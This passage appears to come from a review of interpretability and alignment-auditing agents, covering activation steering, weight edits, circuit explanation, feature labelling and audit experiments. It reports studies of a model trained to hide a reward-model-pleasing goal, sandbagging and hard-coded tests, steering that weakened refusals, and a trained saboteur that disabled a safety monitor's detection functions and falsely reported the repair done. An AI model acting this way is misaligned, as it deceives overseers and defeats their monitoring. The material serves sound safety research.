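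How well steering works depends heavily on which activations are averaged to make the vector. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), average success ranged from 20% to 48% depending on whether those activations came from the prompt, the answer or both, and on which tokens were used.

When steering works, it usually changes other behaviours too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and scored the results on 67. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect, even at strengths that kept the text coherent. Steering in random directions had almost no effect. Some side effects were asymmetric. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

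This is a problem for explanation as well as control. If adding the French direction **r** also makes replies shorter and less cautious, **r** may be a mixture of several things, of which French is only the most visible.

Much recent work compares steering with prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and measured side effects on language quality, general ability and safety. No steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also having worse side effects. Newer methods may be closing the gap. The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested, though prompting was still better at making models write about a given topic.

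Nearly all of these results come from open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not hold for the largest models. But they suggest that an agent shouldn't treat a single successful steering run as proof of what a direction means. It would need to test several steering strengths on many prompts and compare the results with those from a random direction.

### Editing the weights

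Ablation and steering last only as long as the software keeps applying them. Weight editing changes the model's stored weights, so the effect remains the next time anyone runs the model.

Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, is the most familiar way to change weights. There are also methods that calculate an edit directly. One of them produces exactly the same result as directional ablation. Suppose a layer writes **h** by multiplying a list **z** by a weight matrix *W*, so that **h** = *W***z**. Then

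**h** − (**h**·**r**)**r** = (*I* − **rr**ᵀ)**h** = (*I* − **rr**ᵀ)*W***z**

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list as it is, and **rr**ᵀ is the matrix that picks out the part of a list along **r**. Since the bracket doesn't depend on the input, an engineer can multiply it into the weights once and store the result:

*W*′ = (*I* − **rr**ᵀ)*W*

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, give this derivation. For the French direction, the bracket is

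```
I − rrᵀ  =  |  0.64  −0.48 |
            | −0.48   0.36 |
```

A layer that used to write (4, 2) now writes

(0.64 × 4 − 0.48 × 2, −0.48 × 4 + 0.36 × 2) = (1.6, −1.2)

which is what ablation gave. The difference is that no one has to intervene again. If another French sentence would have produced (3, 2), with a projection of 3.4, the edited layer writes (0.96, −0.72), and the projection is again 0.

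In a real transformer, many matrices write to the residual stream, and any one left unedited can put the French direction back. Glass and colleagues list the matrix that turns tokens into numbers at the start, and two in each layer: the output matrix of attention (the part that moves information between tokens) and the output matrix of the block of neurons that follows. A standard 80-layer model would have 161 of them. Some models also have a matrix that encodes each token's position, which *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) includes in its list. Many layers also add a bias, a fixed list of numbers **b** that doesn't depend on the input, which needs the same edit: **b**′ = (*I* − **rr**ᵀ)**b**. Once every matrix and bias that writes to the stream has been multiplied this way, the edited model behaves like the original with the direction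 ablated at every layer and token.

Steering can become permanent too. Glass and colleagues write that the weights can't absorb a constant addition like *a***r**, and this is true of the matrices, because what a matrix contributes depends on its input. But a bias is a constant addition. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that

*W***z** + **b** + *a***r** = *W***z** + (**b** + *a***r**)

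so changing the bias from **b** to **b** + *a***r** has the same effect as steering at that layer on every token. Llama models have no biases in these places, so an engineer would have to add one.

An edit has the same side effects as the intervention it copies, and they apply to every user and every prompt. Changing the weights by training doesn't avoid the trade-off between control and quality either. Xu and colleagues compared steering with two kinds of fine-tuning and found a similar pattern in all three, with the text becoming less coherent and useful the harder they pushed towards a concept.

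An edit to a model's weights lasts through further training, but its effect on behaviour may not. Glass and colleagues edited five models to give briefer answers by strengthening a brevity direction in the weights. On prompts that asked for a brief summary, average length fell from 108 tokens to 61. They then fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary data. Three of the five stayed as brief or became briefer, one lost most of the effect, and one returned to its original length. Yet across all their experiments, including those on a second behaviour, fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the change to the weights. In the models that became wordy again, fine-tuning had offset the edit without undoing it. Someone who saw only that the fifth model's answers were long again would wrongly conclude that the edit was gone, while a check of the weights alone would miss the lost brevity.

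### From a temporary test to a permanent edit

The arithmetic has two consequences for any rule that separates describing a model from changing it. First, a causal description needs intervention, because showing what a feature does normally requires changing an activation or a weight. Grant and colleagues observe that even researchers who find features by correlation, as with SAEs, often rely on interventions as the final check. An agent that could only read would be limited to claims like "this direction is active on French text", which is roughly what OpenAI's labels provided in 2023.

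The second is that a successful temporary intervention can already specify a permanent edit. Suppose an agent reports that ablating **r** at every layer stops a model from replying in French. If the report includes the numbers in **r**, an engineer can calculate the new weights with the formula above, without training or further research. For steering, the engineer also needs the layer and the strength *a*, which the agent had to choose in order to run the test.

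Researchers have extended this to more complicated interventions. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns steering vectors into edits of particular components. *WAQS* (2026) describes steering that adapts to the input but uses only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so engineers can still build it into the weights. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) converts the effect of a prompt into lasting changes to the weights, so even an experiment on inputs can lead to an edit.

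Converting a test result into an edit has limits. A patch copies a value from one run, so it doesn't provide a single change that works for every input. A plain-language label such as "informal French" helps an engineer decide where to look, but it contains no numbers to put into a formula. An edit that follows exactly from a test can still be bad if the test covered only a few dozen prompts.

### Touch, persistence and use

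Whether an operation changes a model involves three separate questions: whether it touches the model's internals, whether its effect persists, and whether anyone uses the changed model. Only the first two can be answered from the operation alone.

| Operation | Touches the inside? | Persists? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | No, only copies them | No |
| Changing the input | No | Only while the new text is in the input |
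| Ablation or patching | Yes, the activations | No, ends with the run |
| Steering | Yes, the activations | Only while software keeps adding the vector |
| Weight editing | Yes, the weights | Yes, once someone saves the new weights |

Some lasting edits are easy to undo. An engineer can subtract *a***r** from an edited bias to recover the original. But editing the weights to remove a direction destroys information. Multiplying by (*I* − **rr**ᵀ) turns both (4, 2) and (1.6, −1.2) into (1.6, −1.2), so the engineer can't recover the original weights from the edited ones alone and would need a saved copy.

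An operation can also have a strong effect without touching the model's internals. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searched for text that, when added to the end of a prompt, would move the model's activations to where a steering vector would have put them. For a vector that makes the model write in German, the added text reproduced the effect almost perfectly, though the experiment used only 30 prompts and success depended heavily on the concept.

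People may change a model for a brief test or for long-term use. A researcher might edit a copy of a model's weights, run a hundred test prompts and delete the copy the same afternoon. A company might leave its model's weights alone but add a steering vector to every customer's conversation for a year. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of steering is a way of adapting a model, like fine-tuning or prompting, and not just a research technique. Comparing the weights before and after would reveal the researcher's edit but not the company's steering.

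## Agents that explain circuits, and whether autonomy improves the explanations

A circuit is a set of components in a network that together carry out a particular task. In a language model, most of these components are attention heads. Each layer has several heads, and each head copies information to a token from earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. The rest are MLPs, the blocks of neurons in each layer.

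The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 small and performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Researchers worked out in 2022 that some attention heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

Software can already find many of the components in a circuit, but explaining what each one does still takes people a long time. Haklay and colleagues gave this job to their agent.

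### One head, step by step

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1. It receives 20 example prompts, one component to explain, and some initial results. It can write new prompts, use the logit lens, look up which tokens a head attends to, or patch the component by replacing its output with its output from another prompt. Its instructions require patching.

Haklay and colleagues published part of a run on head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), one of the three name movers:

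1. **First results.** At the final "to", the head gives 81% of its attention to "Joseph" when Gregory is the giver, and 87% to "Ryan" when Kenneth is. The logit lens shows the head's output strongly promoting the same name.
2. **Hypotheses.** The agent lists five. The head might find the recipient of a gift, or whichever person isn't acting, whatever the verb. It might also just attend to names early in the sentence.
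3. **Experiments.** The agent replaces the giving verbs with "talked to" and "listened to", changes the order of the names, adds a third person, and patches in activations from other prompts.
4. **Answer.** The head attends to the person who isn't acting and promotes that name. Removing its contribution lowers the probability of the right answer by 0.08 to 0.16.

This is close to the published explanation. The agent added that the head ignores companies and other non-human recipients, which it had tested. It also claimed, without testing it, that such specialisation "makes evolutionary sense".

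Once the agent has described every component, Claude sorts them into groups with similar functions, using only the descriptions and the evidence in them.

### The one-shot baseline did about as well

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six published circuit analyses, covering models from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-7B and circuits of 8 to 64 components. As judge, GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to the closest human explanation for that circuit. The agent went through every circuit three times and made 6,382 tool calls in all, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component.

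For comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 explained the same components in one shot. It received results from all the tools on ten prompts, including patching with ten randomly chosen counterfactual prompts. This was much better evidence than GPT-4 had for OpenAI's 2023 labels, which were based on activations alone. The main difference from the agent was that Claude couldn't get any further results.

The two did about equally well, often but not consistently matching the human explanations. A fixed procedure can also be useful with a smaller model. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used GPT-5 mini, without an agent, to produce useful groups and labels for the features in 15 diagrams of how features influence one another.

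A standard set of results may be enough to explain these circuits. The test may also be too coarse to show a difference, since the judge had only two to seven human explanations to choose from. In one task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The published analysis of this task has just two groups, one with all the heads and the other with all the MLPs, so even a vague description of a head would probably match the right group.

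### Why matching published results is a weak test

Human explanations can be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. It may do so more reliably on IOI prompts, but the label is at best incomplete, and an agent that reports this gets a lower score on the test.

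They found a similar problem in LLaMA-7B. The published analysis says that 40 attention heads fetch the right object in prompts about which item is in which box, but on 500 examples, several of these heads often attended to something else, promoted the wrong object, or made the right one less likely.

The score also doesn't depend on how a system reached its answer. An agent that finds the right answer by ruling out four alternatives gets the same credit as a model that guesses it from the first ten prompts.

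Claude may also have read the answers during training. When the researchers asked it about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it correctly named all three name movers and all four heads that suppress attention to the repeated name. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit. Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analyses, and its explanations mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so a reader wouldn't have noticed that it might be recalling the circuit. For the box task, Claude said it didn't know the published result but guessed an algorithm much like the published one.

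### Separating recall from reasoning

If Claude was simply reciting what it remembered about the IOI circuit, corrupting the experimental results shouldn't have affected its answers much. Haklay and colleagues therefore mixed each real result with a randomly shuffled version of it:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The results are real at α = 0 and entirely shuffled at α = 1. The researchers tested seven values of α, three times each. Both the agent and the one-shot system scored nearly as well as they had with real results up to α = 0.7, and much worse above that.

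The drop shows that the evidence mattered. The flat stretch before it is harder to interpret, because the real pattern can survive a lot of noise. Suppose the logit lens gives the recipient's name a probability of 0.9, and shuffling moves that 0.9 to a random word. At α = 0.6, the name keeps at least 0.36 and the random word gets about 0.54. The random word looks more important on a single prompt, but if it changes from prompt to prompt, the recipient's name still stands out over ten prompts.

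The drop also doesn't show that Claude could have explained the circuit without having read about it. The agent is instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so a model that knew the answer might still abandon it when the data supported a different one. Remembering the answer could also have helped it interpret the clean results.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also devised a score that needs no human explanations. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model's output. The researchers exchanged two sets of weights separately. The key and query weights (KQ) determine which tokens a head attends to, and the output and value weights (OV) determine what it writes to the residual stream. The distance between two heads is

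dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ [√JSD_KQ(*h*₁, *h*₂) + √JSD_OV(*h*₁, *h*₂)]

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change after each swap. It is 0 if they stay the same.

A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. The silhouette score measures this. For each head, let *a* be its average distance from the others in its group and *b* its average distance from the nearest other group. Its score is

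*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

which runs from −1 to 1. A head with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3 scores 0.33. Averaged over all the heads in a circuit, the results were:

| Task | Random groups | Human experts | Agent, mean (best) | One-shot, mean (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
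| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Items in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

(The task about years is missing, presumably because all its heads belong to one group.)

Both systems beat random grouping but, on average, trailed the experts. The agent was ahead of one-shot on the two IOI circuits and slightly behind on the other three. The difference was smaller than the variation between runs for IOI in Pythia-160M, acronyms and object colours. It was about equal to that variation for IOI in GPT-2 small, and about twice that variation for items in boxes, where one-shot led. So the agent also has no clear advantage on a score that doesn't depend on published answers. This score tests only whether the right heads are grouped together, so a group could score well even if its description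 were completely wrong.

This matters for a rule that lets agents describe models but not change them, because checking a description here involves altering weights. The LLaMA-7B circuit has 64 heads, which form 2,016 pairs. Testing two swaps per pair on 40 examples takes about 161,000 runs of an altered model. The researchers made the swaps themselves, but an agent that checked its own groups would need the same access to the weights.

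If the software restored the weights after the test, comparing them before and after would show no change. A rule against any change to the weights would still forbid the test. But a programmer could get the same outputs without changing the stored weights, by calculating what each head would produce with the other's weights and patching in the results, so whether the rule allowed the experiment would depend on how the programmer wrote the code.

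### Circuits with known answers

Another way to rule out recall is to build circuits that nobody has written about. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. One transformer calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks. Because the researchers had the programs, they knew what all 163 components did.

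The agent, HyVE, first writes code to observe a component, then proposes a hypothesis and tests it by ablation or patching. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times. Finally, it describes what the whole circuit does. The table shows how often HyVE was right, and what happened when the researchers removed either the tests or the initial observations.

| Driving model | Full agent | Without tests | Without observations | Code that ran |
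|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 60% | 59% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 65% | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 69% | 73% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 25% | 24% | 23% | 62% |

Testing helped every model, by 1 to 14 percentage points. This is better evidence that experiments help than the comparison by Haklay and colleagues, though it measures something slightly different. The version without tests still designed its own observations, so it had more freedom than a one-shot system.

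The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but had more trouble testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half its code failed to run. Claude's code usually worked, but its tests more often left part of the hypothesis untested. In one case, an agent proposed that an MLP detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens, then ran a test that couldn't show whether earlier tokens mattered.

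Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, which ran on the same Claude model as HyVE but was free to choose its own methods. With this extra autonomy, it ran fewer experiments than HyVE but identified the task just as often, 77% of the time. It intervened on the circuit in only 15 cases, relied on observation in 12, and in the other four inferred the answer from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

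The choice of language model behind the agent could matter a great deal when the obvious explanation is wrong. One test of HyVE used ten components that a published analysis had linked to adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B. Some appeared important under the logit lens but had little causal effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the ten correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been the best at identifying what the small circuits did, described only one correctly. Its errors often came from treating a logit-lens signal as proof that a component caused the answer.

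### Finding and labelling features

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent, InterpAgent, works on features from sparse autoencoders. It can begin with a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text". One part of the system runs prompts from different groups through the model and looks for features reliably more active on one group. A language model then discards unconvincing candidates. For Romance languages, it kept 18 of 2,453 candidates.

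Another part writes labels and tests them, as with the French feature whose first label mentioned only technology. It ranks competing labels on seven measures, including whether a language model can use the label to pick out text that activates the feature, and how much more the feature activates on matching prompts than on controls. If two quite different labels do about equally well, it reports both, as with one feature that seemed to respond either to code and equations or to medical research.

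Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the one-shot label with labels from four rounds of refinement. If all five labels were equally good, one of the four refined labels would rank first 80% of the time by chance. A refined label ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, which is about what chance would produce. With GPT-4o mini the figure was 64%, and the one-shot label ranked first more often than any single refined label.

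Choosing the best of five labels may still give a better label than writing only one, but writing five one-shot labels and testing them all could give the same benefit. InterpAgent's evaluation has no control for this, although Li and colleagues ran a similar one for SAIA, comparing it with the best of ten attempts by another agent.

The measures are also noisy, because the agent writes a new set of test prompts for each label. Two of its labels for the French feature described informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. The matching prompts for one label activated the feature 2.2 standard deviations more than the controls did, while those for the other activated it 0.7 standard deviations less.

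*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for refinement. It compares its agent with one-shot labels in the style of Neuronpedia, a public library of features, using GPT-5 and the same starting examples for both. For one feature in Qwen3 4B, the one-shot label was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't".

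Across 120 features in three models, text written to fit SAGE's labels activated the feature 59% of the time on average, against 30% for the one-shot labels. SAGE's advantage in predicting activations on existing text was much smaller, 0.71 against 0.64. The first test suits SAGE especially well because SAGE refines its labels by writing text and checking whether it activates the feature. Still, if text written to fit a label doesn't activate the feature, the label is a poor guide for further experiments.

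Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, scored labels both on sentences that should activate the feature and on near misses that shouldn't. Their agent, DAFI, raised its score from 82% for its first hypothesis to 91% after refinement. Both scores come from the same starting evidence, but DAFI also used the score to decide which labels needed more work, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

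DAFI also increases each feature's activation and records which words become more likely. It had good descriptions of both what activates the feature and what the feature promotes for 215 features, and the two differed in 71% of them. One feature activates on text about tourism and promotes particular destinations, such as Malibu and Kauai, which a label based only on activating text would miss.

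Finding out what a feature promotes can also reveal how to disable a safeguard. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando asked InterpAgent for a feature related to explosives and steered Gemma 2 2B strongly against it. The model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request about explosives but still refused an unrelated illicit one. They tested this on very few prompts, and withheld the feature's number and the steering recipe so that others couldn't use them to bypass the safeguard.

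### What the choice of experiments adds

Autonomy seems to help most when a label is too broad and the right counterexample would show this, as "won't" and "don't" did. It helps less when the standard results already contain the answer, or when a model can guess it. It also costs more. With GPT-4o mini, InterpAgent cost 34 times as much per feature as one-shot labelling, though still less than a cent. Unrestricted Claude Code scored 94% on DAFI's activation test, slightly above DAFI, but it was tested on only 25 features and used about 17 times as many tokens per feature.

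More experiments don't guarantee a better answer, because the agent also has to interpret the results correctly. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts and asked them to find the best feature for each among 131,072 in Gemma 2 9B. Claude Opus 5 did this well for "cat". It rejected a candidate that scored 33 on sentences about cats but 44 on "Copycat killer", concluding that it detected the letters "cat". For Portuguese, Opus wrote sensible comparisons but then chose a feature that had been more active on its English text than on its Portuguese one. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about three times as many test texts per concept as Kimi K3, but came seventh overall, while Kimi K3 came first.

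The best agents' features were nearly as good as the experts' at distinguishing a concept from similar text, scoring 92.9 against 98.9. When the researchers used the features for steering, the best agent's features scored 31.5 and the experts' scored 57.8. Tan and colleagues take this as a weakness in the agents' causal research. But the agents could only measure activations during their search, not test steering, while some of the experts' features came from a public collection already used for steering. Part of the gap may therefore come from the agents' inability to intervene on the model.

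Giving agents more tools for reading a model won't necessarily close such gaps. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, reports that interpretability agents have seen no clear gains from activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

Tan and colleagues see their benchmark as measuring one part of recursive self-improvement. They say an "essential next step" towards a closed loop is to feed the features that agents find directly into model editing and further training.

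## Auditing agents at frontier laboratories

An agent that explains a neuron or an attention head starts with a part of the model that someone has already chosen. An alignment audit searches the whole model for goals or behaviours that its developers didn't intend, and the auditor doesn't know where to look or whether there is anything to find. The audit has to examine the model's goals as well as its behaviour, because two models can give the same good answers for different reasons. One may aim to help people, while the other has learned that such answers score well in training, and they could act very differently once the scoring stops.

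### A model with a planted goal

To check whether audits work, researchers need a model whose hidden goal they already know. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained such a model and ran what they call an auditing game, in which four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its goal.

The planted goal was to please reward models. A reward model is a network that scores another model's answers during training, and flaws in its scoring can teach the other model bad habits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired the goal. Its training text included invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as favouring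 recipes with chocolate and marking down advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Marks and colleagues found that it also acted on biases that this training had left out, so it had learned a general aim as well as a set of habits.

Three of the four teams found the goal. They used sparse autoencoders, conversations designed to make the model reveal the goal, and searches of its training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the goal. Anthropic later built an open copy of the target from Llama 3.3 70B, and simple conversational methods failed on that too.

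A person can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers can restart an agent from the same point as often as they like, so they can measure whether a tool helps by comparing many runs with the tool and many without it.

### Anthropic's three agents

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three agents in July 2025, each for a different job in an audit. Boyer (2025), in reading-group notes with the same title, lists what each one receives and can use:

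| Agent | Starts with | Tools | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | A model that may have something wrong with it | Conversation, search of the training data, interpretability tools | A report on the root cause and the behaviours that follow from it |
| Evaluation agent | A person's description of one behaviour | Claude Code, access to the target, sometimes a prompt that triggers the behaviour | A test of how often a model shows the behaviour |
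| Breadth-first red-teamer | A short idea for how to probe the target | Conversation, control of the target's instructions and surroundings | A transcript for people to review |

The investigator spends three to eight hours on one model. The evaluation agent works more like a programmer. In one published run, it planned to read the existing files, then write pairs of questions, one framed as AI safety and the other neutral. It would then write a script to put the questions to the target and grade the answers, and try out the finished test.

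The red-teaming agent stops after one conversation with the target model, but Anthropic runs hundreds of these conversations in parallel. The agent can write the opening of the target's replies, invent tools for the target to use, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.

### The bottled-water run

Anthropic published part of an investigation of the model with the planted goal:

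1. The investigator used its interpretability tools and formed the hypothesis that the target recommends bottled water too often.
2. It asked the target for advice about a trip to Switzerland.
3. The target suggested packing bottled water, and the investigator wrote "BINGO!"

The advice is odd for a country with good tap water, so it supports the hypothesis. But one reply can't show how often the target does this, and the investigator would need to ask an ordinary version of Haiku the same question to know how unusual it is. To win the game, the investigator also had to infer the cause of habits like this one, which is that the model has learned what reward models supposedly rate highly.

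A rule that let agents describe models but not change them would allow every step in this excerpt. The agent got ideas for what to ask from interpretability tools and tested them in an ordinary conversation.

### Why combining reports helped

A single investigator won the game 13% of the time under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* gives a range of 10–13%. Like MAIA, the investigator tended to stick to an early hypothesis. Anthropic therefore ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent continue from their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

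According to Boyer, this second agent started with ten randomly chosen reports. If each had a 13% chance of being right, independently of the others, at least one would be right in about 75% of cases (1 − 0.87¹⁰). The agent succeeded in 42%, so it may often have received the right answer and failed to recognise it.

Even 42% could be too high an estimate for other models. Anthropic used the same game to develop and test the investigator, and acknowledges that the results may be unrepresentative despite its precautions against overfitting.

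The tools' usefulness also depended on their training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the 2025 investigator could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, but not with one whose training data lacked the documents about the Oxford study. The autoencoder may have been mainly an elaborate way to search the training data. Boyer adds that success fell sharply when the interpretability tools drew on data from all three stages of the target's training. An auditor of a real model could have the same problem, because they wouldn't know which stage's data to leave out.

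### Ten planted quirks

Anthropic tested the other two agents on ten models with simpler problems. Before the conversation, each model received instructions, called a system prompt, to behave in some unwanted way.

The evaluation agent succeeded if its test could distinguish the altered model from a normal one, and it succeeded in 88% of runs. VentureBeat mentions five runs per model, which would make 44 successes out of 50. According to Boyer, having a prompt that triggered the behaviour made the agent's tests worse, and its plans tended to have too many measures and too few samples.

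The red-teaming agent was not told what to look for. It tried 255 ideas twice each, and a filter kept the 60 most worrying conversations. The agent found seven of the ten behaviours, but people still had to read the transcripts to see which ones mattered.

Both agents had trouble with the same few quirks, including research sandbagging, where a model deliberately does poor research, and hard-coding, where it writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Boyer observes that the red-teamer set fairly easy programming problems. A model that can pass the tests honestly may never need to cheat, so hard-coding wouldn't appear.

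Some of the successes came too easily. The red-teamer sometimes found a quirk through the target's system prompt, which wouldn't work if the behaviour came from training. In another case, the target had instructions to become peppier as the conversation went on, and the red-teamer became peppier too.

Anthropic warns that planted behaviours may not resemble the ones that real models develop. Boyer reports that the investigator detected real models' ability to produce harmful content but missed subtler problems, such as blackmail and taking too much initiative. But the red-teamer helped audit Claude Opus 4 before its release. One of its findings was that two copies of the model, left to talk to each other for long enough, very often drift into expressions of "spiritual bliss". For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since built 56 models that don't admit to their planted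 behaviours when asked.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replayed the hidden-goal game with a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) contains two networks that start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives one activation, **h**, and writes a description of it, *z*. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training the two together reduces the average error:

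loss = average of ‖**h** − AR(*z*)‖²

Here AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The finished NLAs accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

As with sparse autoencoders, a low error doesn't guarantee a true description. On a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The false claims are usually related to the passage's subject, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers rely more on repeated themes than on details.

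In the new game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drove the auditing agent. The researchers chose it because it had no knowledge of the published paper about the game, which reduces the recall problem that affected the tests on well-known circuits. They also trained the NLA on general text, without the Oxford documents. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the reply, and found descriptions containing "known reward model biases".

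Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data. The researchers hadn't seen agents do this reliably with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any version of the game. They revealed individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

The NLA didn't help much in finding more of the biases. The layer mattered, since an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. The grading may also have favoured the NLA somewhat, because the researchers changed the rubric to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The old rubric undervalued such evidence, and they checked the new one against their own grades for 22 reports.

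Agents that could search only the early training text, where the Oxford documents were, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with all the data assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly looked there.

The reconstructor also makes it possible to turn a description into an intervention. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description at the line break suggested that the model was planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, **Δ**, gave them a direction for steering:

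**h**′ = **h** + α‖**h**‖ × **Δ**/‖**Δ**‖

The number α sets the steering strength. When α was high enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house", though the steering worked only about half the time. So anyone with a reconstructor can compute a steering direction from a plain-language description.

### Catching an open saboteur

Anthropic's broadest pre-release check tests a model through conversation. In October 2025 the company published Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model receives a short scenario idea and probes the target model in a simulated setting. A second version, released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios and changes meant to make the simulations harder to recognise as tests.

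In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of audit would detect a model working against the company. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal code, and told it to sabotage Anthropic's work. They then removed the instruction and trained new models on its answers. This produced three saboteurs, two from a prompt to do subtle damage and one from a prompt to do as much damage as possible. Two other models had no sabotage training.

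An internal version of Petri, with the same settings as in a real audit, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenario ideas. Bowman, who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models without knowing which was which. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32.

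Working alone, the agent identified only the most destructive saboteur. Its notes on individual transcripts were almost always correct, but the evidence in them was lost in its overall reports and average scores. For example, if 20 transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest score 3, the average is 3.07, barely higher than if every transcript scored 3. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

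Part of the difficulty was specific to this experiment, because even the two harmless models misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5. Compared with the released model, all three saboteurs would have stood out on their scores alone.

In one transcript, a saboteur received an urgent request to repair a program that monitors AI models for dangerous behaviour. The program kept running out of memory. The saboteur made two of the program's detection functions return empty lists, so they would never find anything, and reported that it was fixed.

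In another transcript, an employee pressed the model to release another AI system without authorisation, and it refused, as a well-behaved model should. But in its private reasoning, it mentioned a "hidden goal" of sabotage, and considered whether the request was a test and whether refusing would earn it more freedom later. The auditor could catch this model because it wrote its intentions down, so the transcript is less reassuring about models that conceal their aims.

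None of the saboteurs was trained to evade audits. A saboteur that recognised tests could behave well throughout them, and one that worked only slightly below its ability might never produce an incriminating transcript. Treutlein and colleagues say that to catch the second kind, an auditor would have to look at average performance over many tasks, which their agents haven't yet done effectively. They also doubt that a more realistic saboteur's private reasoning would reveal the sabotage so readily.

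### How audits inform releases

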